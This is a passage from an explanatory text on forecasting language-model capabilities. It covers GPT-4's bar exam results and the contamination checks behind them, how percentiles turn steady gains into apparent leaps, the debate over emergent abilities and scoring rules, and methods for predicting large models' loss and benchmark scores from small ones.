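Martínez also tested whether GPT-4's score of 298 was valid. He bought the NCBE's practice questions and repeated the multiple-choice experiment. Katz and colleagues had done 18 runs, three for each combination of two prompts and three temperatures (the temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). Martínez did 50 runs and tried two more temperatures. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result, and neither the temperature nor the choice between the two prompts made a significant difference.

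Larger changes to the prompt did affect the score. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9% right. With a detailed prompt that included sample questions with explained answers, it got 79.5%. These results convert to about 150 and 164 points, the 70th and 95th percentiles among July candidates.

Martínez was more critical of the written scores. Official graders receive detailed guidelines for each question, but Katz and colleagues report using no formal rubric. The Maryland answers they used as a benchmark are of uncertain value, because the state describes them as neither average nor necessarily perfect, and Martínez could not establish what grades they had received. Official graders are also trained, and they practise on 30 anonymous sample essays until they all apply the same standard. The two authors reported no such training and knew which model they were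 grading.

The researchers asked other people to check some of the answers, and those people gave grades at least as high as the researchers' own. The draft calls these answers "blinded samples", while the published paper calls them "selected samples". The published paper also states that the researchers could not replicate the NCBE's grading process.

The grading would have to be badly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed. It scored 28 points above the usual passing score of 270, so its average written grade would have to fall from 4.2 to below about 3.4 out of 6. Its percentile is much more sensitive to grading errors. Under the researchers' conversion method, grading too generously by only about a quarter of a grade would make the written score nine points too high. Martínez calculates that correcting an error of that size would drop GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July candidates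 on the written half of the exam.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

GPT-4 could also have scored well because its training data contained the exam. To check, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random 50-character strings from it, and searched the pre-training data for them. A question counted as contaminated if any of its three strings appeared there. OpenAI found no contamination in the bar exam, and Katz and colleagues say OpenAI checked every question they used.

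The search could miss a reworded question, because a small difference is enough to prevent a match. It matched only questions, so it could also miss text that explained the right answer without repeating the question. OpenAI did not search the post-training data, which it thought was too small to contain many exam questions.

OpenAI's table of detailed results lists 400 questions for the bar exam, which has only 208. It also lists GPT-4's score as 74.5%, which is 298 divided by the 400 points available. OpenAI apparently entered points in place of questions, so the table does not confirm how many questions OpenAI checked.

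A model does not necessarily benefit from having exam questions in its training data. OpenAI flagged 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged questions right and 84% of the others, so leaving out the flagged ones raised its estimated score from 163 to 169. OpenAI also flagged both essay prompts on the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and most of the material in two AP English exams. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the GRE essays or either AP exam. A model that has seen an essay prompt has not necessarily seen a good essay, but exposure to the questions does not explain which scores rose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

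### How percentiles turn points into leaps

Martínez points out that GPT-4's reported rise from the 10th percentile to the 90th was far larger than its gain on any other exam. Part of the rise comes from the way percentiles work and would appear even if scores improved steadily, so a forecaster might mistake it for a sudden change in the model.

If February scores follow a bell curve with a median of 264 and 298 at the 90th percentile, the standard deviation is about 26.5 points, because the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median and 34/1.28 is about 26.5. GPT-3.5's score of 213 is then 51 points, or 1.92 standard deviations, below the median, at about the 3rd percentile. A hypothetical model that scored 255, about halfway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, would be at about the 37th percentile.

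For July, the median is 282 and 298 is at the 68th percentile, which gives a standard deviation of about 34 points.

| Score | February percentile | July percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 213 (GPT-3.5) | 3rd | 2nd |
| 255 (imaginary model) | 37th | 21st |
| 298 (GPT-4) | 90th | 68th |

The two steps are almost the same size, 42 and 43 points. In February, the first adds 34 percentile points and the second adds 53. In July, they add 19 and 47. The Illinois charts give similar figures for a score of 255, so the unequal percentile gains are not just a product of the bell curve.

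An extra exam point raises a candidate's percentile most where scores are most common. Near the February median, each point moves a candidate past about 1.5% of the others, compared with only about 0.24% near a score of 213. A model's percentile therefore barely changes as its score rises at the low end, then climbs quickly as the score passes through the middle. The climb slows again above GPT-4's score of 298, and an increase from there to 341 would add less than 10 percentile points on the February exam.

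OpenAI's GRE results show the same effect with real models. On the quantitative section, GPT-4 scored 16 points more than GPT-3.5 and rose from the 25th percentile to the 80th. On the verbal section, it gained 15 points but rose only from the 63rd percentile to the 99th, because GPT-3.5 had already outscored most of the test-takers in the middle. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, GPT-4's rating was 392 compared with GPT-3.5's 260, but both ratings were below the 5th percentile.

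GPT-4's 85-point gain is still large, and it moved the score from well below every state's passing score to well above it. But a forecaster should predict the score and convert it to a percentile afterwards, using a comparison group chosen in advance. Otherwise the same answers could meet a forecast of "the 90th percentile" when compared with February test-takers but miss it when compared with July's.

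### Exams that jumped and exams that barely moved

Even in raw scores, GPT-4's gains varied widely between exams. On the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, it scored 87 out of 150, about twice GPT-3.5's 43. On GRE Writing, both models scored 4 out of 6. It is hard to find a rule that would have predicted, before training, which exams would show large gains.

A low GPT-3.5 score left more room to improve, but it did not reliably predict a large gain for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 scored 2 out of 5 on four of the AP exams. GPT-4 scored 5 in macroeconomics and 4 in chemistry, but still scored 2 in both English exams.

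GPT-4 scored 140 out of 200 on the written half of the bar exam, compared with ChatGPT's 97, so its poor progress on GRE Writing and AP English does not show that models improve only at answering questions and not at writing essays. The results may differ because English graders reward style and interpretation, whereas bar graders reward knowledge of the law. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to think of after seeing the scores. Martínez instead treats GPT-4's poor progress on other essay exams as a reason to doubt its bar essay grades.

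Grouping exams by subject works no better. GPT-4's score doubled on the AMC 12, a school mathematics contest, but fell on the similar AMC 10. The drop was from six right answers out of 25 to five, so it may be chance. Even so, a forecast of a clear gain on the AMC 10 would have been wrong.

GPT-4's gains also varied by subject within the bar exam. It scored about 40 percentage points higher than ChatGPT in contracts but only 12 points higher in real property. The change from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT would have been a poor guide to these gains. ChatGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 in civil procedure, criminal law and torts, but GPT-4 then outscored ChatGPT by 22 to 35 points in all three.

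Some of this unevenness comes from coarse grading scales. A 2 in AP English Language covers the 14th to the 44th percentile, so GPT-4 could have improved considerably without reaching a 3. Forecasters would do better to predict the share of questions answered correctly, as OpenAI did when it forecast pass rates on programming problems.

Averages over many exams also look easier to forecast than single results. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after its post-training on the multiple-choice sections of a range of exams, which did not include the bar exam. The average score hardly changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. This is encouraging for forecasting because it suggests that most of the ability measured by these questions came from pre-training, the stage that scaling laws describe. But the score rose by 13 percentage points on AP Chemistry and fell by 13 on AP Microeconomics, so an accurate forecast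 of the average would have been little help in predicting either result.

### From exam scores to legal work

Martínez gives several reasons to doubt that a model's UBE score shows how well it would do legal work. The exam covers general principles instead of any one state's law, and legal practice does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. People take the exam closed-book, but a model that has learned from an enormous amount of text is in effect taking it open-book. Candidates also have little reason to aim for much more than a pass, so a high percentile means less than it would on an admission test.

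The practical tasks are closer to a lawyer's work, and GPT-4's average of 4.2 on them surprised Katz and colleagues, who had expected it to struggle with the instruction to use only the legal materials provided, which may contradict real law. They still warned that GPT-4 could invent sources or misread facts, and recommended that people check its work.

Later models do much better on the multiple-choice part. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 answered 93.5% of an NCBE practice exam correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 92.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. The practice exam has the same name as the one Katz and colleagues used, but it may be a different edition. Descrybe ran the test to promote its legal product, which scored 100%, and could not rule out that any of the systems had seen the questions in training. The three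 general models gave 52 wrong answers, 49 of them with no sign of uncertainty.

On law school exams, which consist largely of written answers, the gains have been less steady. In a 2023 experiment at the University of Maryland, which Martínez cites, GPT-4's grades ranged from C− to B. When law professors there repeated the experiment in 2025 with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, it earned grades from B to A+. *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (Blair-Stanek and Tobin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 earned grades from B+ to A+ in spring 2026. Blair-Stanek and Tobin think GPT-5.5 may have done slightly worse than o3 overall, because one of o3's two lowest grades resulted from human error and the other from a Supreme Court decision issued after its training data ended. They suggest that progress may be levelling off, but caution that a handful of exams is a small sample. The grading scale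 also stops at A+, which leaves a strong model little room to show improvement.

The same problem affects LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. According to Vals AI's *LegalBench* results, the top models all score close to 88%, so the overall score barely distinguishes them. Scores still vary by type of task, with the best models reaching about 92% at spotting legal issues but at most 84% at analysing rhetoric.

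A model that does well on law exams can still fail most realistic legal assignments. Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results* covers tasks modelled on lawyers' work, and a model passes a task only if it meets every requirement, including the right facts, conclusions and citations. GPT-5.5, which earned at least a B+ on every law school exam, passed 2.1% of these tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1%. Harvey sells legal AI, and its standard is strict. A draft fails if it is missing a single citation, even though a lawyer might still save time by correcting it. But a correct forecast of GPT-5.5's exam grades would have given no basis for predicting how often it could finish a piece of legal work without mistakes.

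The UBE will soon be unavailable for new comparisons. States began replacing it with the NextGen UBE in July 2026, and NCBE (2026) plans to give the old exam for the last time in February 2028. The new exam's scores run from 500 to 750, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing them with scores on the old scale. Researchers can still give old exams to new models, but those exams become more likely to appear in training data each year.

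## Why smooth improvement in loss can come with sudden gains in ability

As models get larger, their loss can fall smoothly while their score on a particular task stays at the level of guessing and then rises steeply. Researchers call abilities that appear in this way emergent. They disagree about whether the jumps reflect sudden changes in the models or only the way people score them. For forecasting, it also matters whether smaller models' results show any sign of a coming jump.

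### Abilities that appeared only in large models

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) argued that large models combine predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. It compared this to the weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day. One of its examples is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right answer less than 1% of the time. A model with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time.

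Loss can fall smoothly while a model gains an ability suddenly, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an addition problem. If the loss on those tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.1, the typical probability of the right token rises from 8% to 90%. The total loss falls by only 0.00024, too little to notice on a chart.

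*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In the paper's charts, scores stay near chance as training compute grows, then rise sharply. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models began to succeed at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and Google's LaMDA models at about 10²³. Some prompting methods followed the same pattern. For example, asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers only above about 10²³ FLOP.

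Even experts can misinterpret a long period in which larger models score no better on a test. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat guessing when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat guessing without a major change of design.

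However, the amount of compute at which an ability appears can vary between families of models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size had scored near chance. Wei and colleagues thought that better training data and differences in design might explain this. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a threshold found in one family will hold for the next.

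### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that many of these jumps come from the choice of scoring rule. They start from a model whose probability of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then for an answer of L tokens:

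accuracy ≈ p^L

For a ten-token answer, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When per-token accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of getting a ten-token answer fully correct rises from 35% to 90%. The earlier improvement from 0.50 to 0.70 is larger, but it raises that chance by only about three percentage points. Small tests make this early progress even harder to see, because a model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

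The paper tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When only completely correct answers earned credit, scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. Scoring the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, showed steady improvement with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

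These results support the explanation, but they come from only four models. One had 6.7 billion parameters and the next largest had 175 billion, so the tests can't show how abruptly performance changed between those sizes.

The paper also examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed signs of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the expected text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, which makes this count stronger evidence that emergence depends on the scoring rule than it would be if most tasks used only these two.

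"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used the Brier score to re-evaluate tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Under the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The paper also created jumps on purpose, using small networks trained to reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when only images with an error below a cutoff were counted, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

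The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case as a hidden score that rises smoothly and a test that reports only how often that score passes a threshold. It adds that combining easy and hard questions can also create an apparent jump. For example, if scores on the easy questions rise from 40% to 60% as models grow, while scores on an equal number of hard ones fall from 40% to 20%, the average stays at 40%. If larger models then improve on both, the average starts to climb, and it looks as though nothing had changed until then.

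### Why a smoother measure may not give a forecast

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that in larger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts." The paper is more cautious. It says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not rule out real ones in language models.

A strict scoring rule can hide slow progress, but it cannot turn slow progress into a rapid jump. Under the formula above, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% requires the loss on each answer token to fall about 22-fold, whatever the length of the answer. If that loss fell as slowly as the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss, with an exponent of −0.15, this would take almost a billion times more compute. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% with only about 13 times more. The loss on addition must therefore have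 fallen far faster than the loss on ordinary text. Even if it fell smoothly, a forecaster who had only the general loss curve would have missed the jump in accuracy.

A forecaster needs a smooth measure of the particular task, chosen before the result is known and measurable in small models. The 2023 paper found its smooth measures after other researchers had reported the jumps. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had measured the loss on correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks. The loss was improving even in small models whose scores were still flat, but the researchers could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, pointing out that the 2023 paper does not explain how to predict which measures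 will show a sudden improvement, or when.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rates on programming problems did meet these conditions, but only for problems that small models sometimes solved.

A measure that improves smoothly and predictably may not be the one people care about. Wei argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, so the reported jumps were real for any practical purpose. Defenders against cyberattacks can likewise face a sudden increase in risk when a model's underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and a mistake at any step ends it. If the model's reliability at each step rises from 90% to 99%, the attack's chance of success rises from 35% to 90%.

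Real attacks may require less reliability. If the model can retry each failed step once, and each attempt is independent, 90% reliability per attempt is enough for a 90% chance that the whole attack succeeds. Help from a skilled person would also make a less capable model dangerous. Turning a smooth forecast of reliability into a forecast of harm would require knowing how many steps the task has and which mistakes the attacker can recover from.

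### From loss to a multiple-choice score

Scores on multiple-choice tests can be hard to forecast even though the model only has to choose an option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced how the link between a model's score and its training compute weakens. It compared models from five families on twelve benchmarks, question by question.

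A multiple-choice score can be calculated in four steps:

1. The model assigns a log probability to the text of the correct option. With the sign reversed, this is the loss on that option.
2. The tester converts the log probability into an ordinary probability. At this stage, the option still competes with everything else the model might write.
3. The tester keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.
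4. The model scores one point if the correct option has the highest probability and zero if it does not.

The third step brings in new information, because the result now depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The loss on the correct option does not determine them. In an invented example, two models answer the same four-option question:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
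| Probability of the correct option | 4% | 6% |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.22 | 2.81 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 3%, 2%, 1% | 10%, 2%, 2% |
| Correct option's share of the four | 40% | 30% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong because it gives one wrong option an even higher probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely results on each question followed compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the correct option was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling in the third step, it was above 0.75 for only about 40%. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

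These errors don't simply average out over a large test. A shift in probability from one wrong option to another can change the score, but only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option. The average probability of wrong options across the test is therefore a poor guide to any particular question.

The 2024 results also weaken the 2023 paper's suggestion to replace accuracy with a smoother measure, the Brier score. Like accuracy, the Brier score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Switching to it did not restore the lost relationship with compute, so a score can rise without a visible jump and still be hard to predict.

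A forecaster could try to predict the probability a model assigns to every option on every question. The researchers saw some hope for this, because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But among questions with the same probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether anyone could fit these trends and extrapolate them accurately.

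### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Scoring rules do not explain every jump. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even when researchers use continuous measures or single-step tasks. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reaches the same conclusion from later experiments, some of which found sharp changes in the loss on individual examples. It adds that researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

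One possibility is that a model must reach a certain general level before it can make any progress on a hard task. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their scores on 12 benchmarks with their pre-training loss instead of their size.

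Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores. On eight benchmarks, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The researchers suggested that this was because the tasks were harder.

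On MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold also appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option, so the right-or-wrong scoring rule did not create it. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they warned that this does not always mean a model is getting better at the task. For example, a model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, even though it is still guessing.

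If abilities depend on loss, a developer can look for them with a small model trained for a long time. Du's group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, using about one-eighteenth of the compute of their largest run, a 32-billion-parameter model. They report the same loss threshold at every size. Once a small model has crossed it, the developer can use a scaling law to estimate when other models trained on the same data will cross it.

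This doesn't help predict an ability that no model has yet shown. Du's group also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each. These stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks, so no one could have predicted the threshold at a loss of 2.2 from their scores. The researchers therefore define an emergent ability as one that models with a lower loss have and those with a higher loss lack. They accept that extrapolation alone will miss some emergent abilities.

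The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their data and their way of dividing text into tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that found the same link between loss and ability across different model designs, but only when the training data stayed the same, and notes that abilities can still be hard to predict. Developers often change their data between generations, so a threshold measured on one model may not apply to its successor.

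Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can have the same average loss but make their errors on different kinds of token. In their tests, a program that used the probabilities of individual tokens predicted benchmark scores better than one that used only average loss.

### Skills learned in discrete units

Another explanation treats general ability as a large collection of separate skills. In the quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a network learns each skill abruptly, and a larger network can learn more of them. The loss falls smoothly because its overall decline is the sum of many small drops at different times.

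The model also explains why loss follows a power law. Suppose a network learns the most common skills first, and the k-th most common skill appears in the data with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). Once the network has learned n skills, the loss due to the remaining ones is roughly proportional to n^−α, a power law. A perfectly regular loss curve is therefore compatible with sudden changes in every individual skill.

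A model may show no improvement on a task that needs several skills until it learns the last of them. Someone who knew which skills the task required could test small models for each one. But nobody has a complete list of the skills needed to predict ordinary text, and a task such as planning an experiment does not divide into obvious parts.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for these jumps during the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers saved copies at regular points during training. In one task, the model sees a sequence, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and must continue it.

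The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose abruptly from one saved copy of the model to the next. Because probability is continuous, a right-or-wrong scoring rule cannot explain the jump. At the same time, some of the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one, began to focus on the places where the sequence had appeared before.

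To check whether these changes caused the improvement, the researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the main obstacle had been learning where to attend.

They then studied the obstacle in artificial tasks, where they knew the correct pattern. In one task, the model had to predict each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The rule for finding those cells was the same at every length, but learning took longer as the rows grew. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right cells, the model learned almost immediately.

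A sudden gain in ability during training can cause a jump in ability between finished models of different sizes. Larger models learned the repetition task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. If every model trains for the same number of steps, the ability can seem to require a minimum size when the smaller models may only have needed more training.

These experiments used simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers do not know whether the results extend to more sophisticated abilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, but it too covered only small models.

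### Differences between random seeds

Two training runs with the same design, data and compute can also produce models with different abilities if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's initial parameters and the order of the training data. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot tell whether a larger model succeeded because of its size or partly because of a lucky seed.

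Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from 200 random seeds at each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on numbers with 40. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups. Some models had learned a method that worked for the longer numbers, while others nearly always failed.

As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success once successful runs became the majority. A chart based on one run per model size would usually show this jump but not the gradual change.

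Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has about a one-in-three chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes. Another researcher might see a success at the second size and a failure at the third, and conclude that larger models are worse.

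Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure based on loss. They also found one truly abrupt change. No model below a minimum size could add the longer numbers, but a few models just above it could do so well. Most models succeeded only when they were considerably larger. A developer who trained many small models might therefore find rare early successes that a single run would miss.

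The researchers found a similar split on MMLU. Training many language models from scratch was too expensive, so they made 80 versions of a trained model with half a billion parameters, randomly resetting the upper layer in each, and trained them further. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, some versions scored close to zero because they did not produce answers in the required format. The others scored 25%, the level expected from guessing, or higher. A model three times as large scored roughly 25% or higher after every random reset.

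This split reflected the format of the test as much as the knowledge being tested. A benchmark score can jump because a model has learned to answer multiple-choice questions, even if its knowledge of the subject has grown slowly. Testers who miss this could conclude that a model lacks an ability when their test has failed to elicit it.

The general training losses from the 80 seeds formed a single smooth cluster, with no such split. Even with an accurate loss forecast, no one could therefore have predicted from the loss alone that some models would succeed at the test and others would fail.

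Larger models succeeded more consistently in most of these experiments, so chance may matter less for an ability that is already well within a model's reach. It matters most near the point where the ability first appears, which is also where a safety forecast would be most useful. In that range, the forecast should give both the probability of success and the score to expect if the model succeeds. But a developer that can afford only one full-size run will see only one success or failure, which isn't enough to tell whether a forecast of 70% was good.

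## Experiments that predict large models from small ones

Researchers who work with cheaper models can check many forecasts, while a developer that trains one frontier model can check only one. They train a series of models of increasing size, keeping the design, data and training method the same, and use the smaller models to predict how the larger ones will perform. With care, they can accurately predict the loss of models much larger than those used to make the forecast. Benchmark scores are much harder to predict, especially when the small models can barely do the task.

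### Loss across a series of models

The Marin Community, an open research group, built the Delphi series of language models to test such predictions. The largest has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the 2026 description of one of the smaller models, reports that the group's registered prediction of the largest model's final loss came within 0.2% of the actual value. Making the prediction took about 1/300 as much compute as training the model. OpenAI extrapolated much further for GPT-4, but Marin published its models, its training code and the data behind its charts, so outsiders can check its work. The largest Delphi model is still far from the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much compute to train.

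Different methods can give very different forecasts from the same small runs. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several on Delphi, using 81 runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict seven larger ones. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to the 81 runs, was off by 0.149, which means misjudging the typical probability of the correct token by about 16%. The most accurate method used TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, to correct the formula's errors. It was off by 0.009 on average, but by 0.032 on the largest run. On the other six, which used 10²¹ or 10²² FLOP, it was off by about 0.005. Marin also had a harder task, since it registered its forecast before anyone knew the results.

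A forecaster also has to train the small models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million, which takes roughly 64 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. At each size they tried random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations per size. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

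Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But about 1,000 training runs with 34 million parameters use only as much compute as one run with a billion. A developer that skips the search could easily train small models badly and wrongly conclude that they are uninformative.

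Even with careful tuning, forecasts far beyond the data were unreliable. When the researchers fitted separate laws to independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. This affected their comparison of two transformer designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they place the layers that keep the network's internal values in a normal range. Post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own floor, but pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. The forecast for very large models therefore depended on an assumption about the floors, which the small runs could not measure.

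### Predicting a score in two steps

General loss is a poor predictor of a model's score on any one task, so forecasters usually predict the task loss first. This is the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers, and it can improve before the score does. Forecasters fit a curve relating task loss to training compute and extend it to the planned run. They then use a second curve, usually S-shaped, to convert task loss into accuracy. The second curve is flat at the bottom, where models are guessing, and at the top, where they get almost everything right.

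In an invented example, three small models take a multiple-choice test with four options per question:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.30 | 26% |
| 10²¹ | 1.15 | 29% |
| 10²² | 1.00 | 38% |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 0.70 | 77% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the task loss by 0.15. Going from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP is two such increases, so the forecast task loss is 0.70. The forecaster then fits an S-curve to the small models' scores:

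accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(8(L − 0.80)))

Here L is the task loss, and 0.25 is the score from guessing. The curve is steepest at a loss of 0.80. At 0.70 it gives an accuracy of 77%.

Either step can go wrong. If the task loss turned out to be 0.75 instead of 0.70, the score would be 70%. It is also hard to fit the S-curve when all the models are near the bottom of it. Suppose the two larger models had scored 30% and 36% instead of 29% and 38%, a difference that could arise by chance on a 1,000-question test. The S-curve through those two points would then give a forecast of 62%.

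A forecaster can reduce this problem by adding stronger models that already exist. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta fitted a straight line to task loss against the logarithm of compute, then fitted an S-curve to accuracy, using both its small models and older Llama 2 models. The small runs used at most 10²² FLOP, and the full run used 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly 4,000 times as much. Meta's forecast for the science questions of ARC Challenge was only slightly too low.

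The S-curve required much less extrapolation than the line. By the usual approximation, the largest Llama 2 model took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the final model used only about 45 times as much compute. Llama 3 405B also answers more than 90% of these questions correctly, where the S-curve is almost flat and an error in the task loss barely changes the predicted score. The result is good evidence for the method on ARC Challenge, but on other benchmarks the same error could change the predicted score much more.

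The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, tested the two-step method on more tasks in 2024. They trained a "ladder" of small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The ladder used about 1% as much compute as the larger models. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on those four also varied considerably between copies of the same model saved shortly before the end of training, so even a perfect method would have had some error.

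Marin also used two steps to forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Delphi's scores were close to chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, so Marin fitted the S-curve to results from other developers' models. This assumes that a given task loss corresponds to the same accuracy regardless of who trained the model or on what data.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

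The two-step method can compound errors, since any mistake in the predicted task loss goes into the S-curve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the task loss and related accuracy to compute with one formula:

−log Q = A/C^α

C is training compute, and the forecaster fits the positive constants A and α separately for each benchmark. Q is accuracy adjusted for guessing, so that chance accuracy becomes 0 and perfect accuracy becomes 1. If guessing gives 25%, for example, a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

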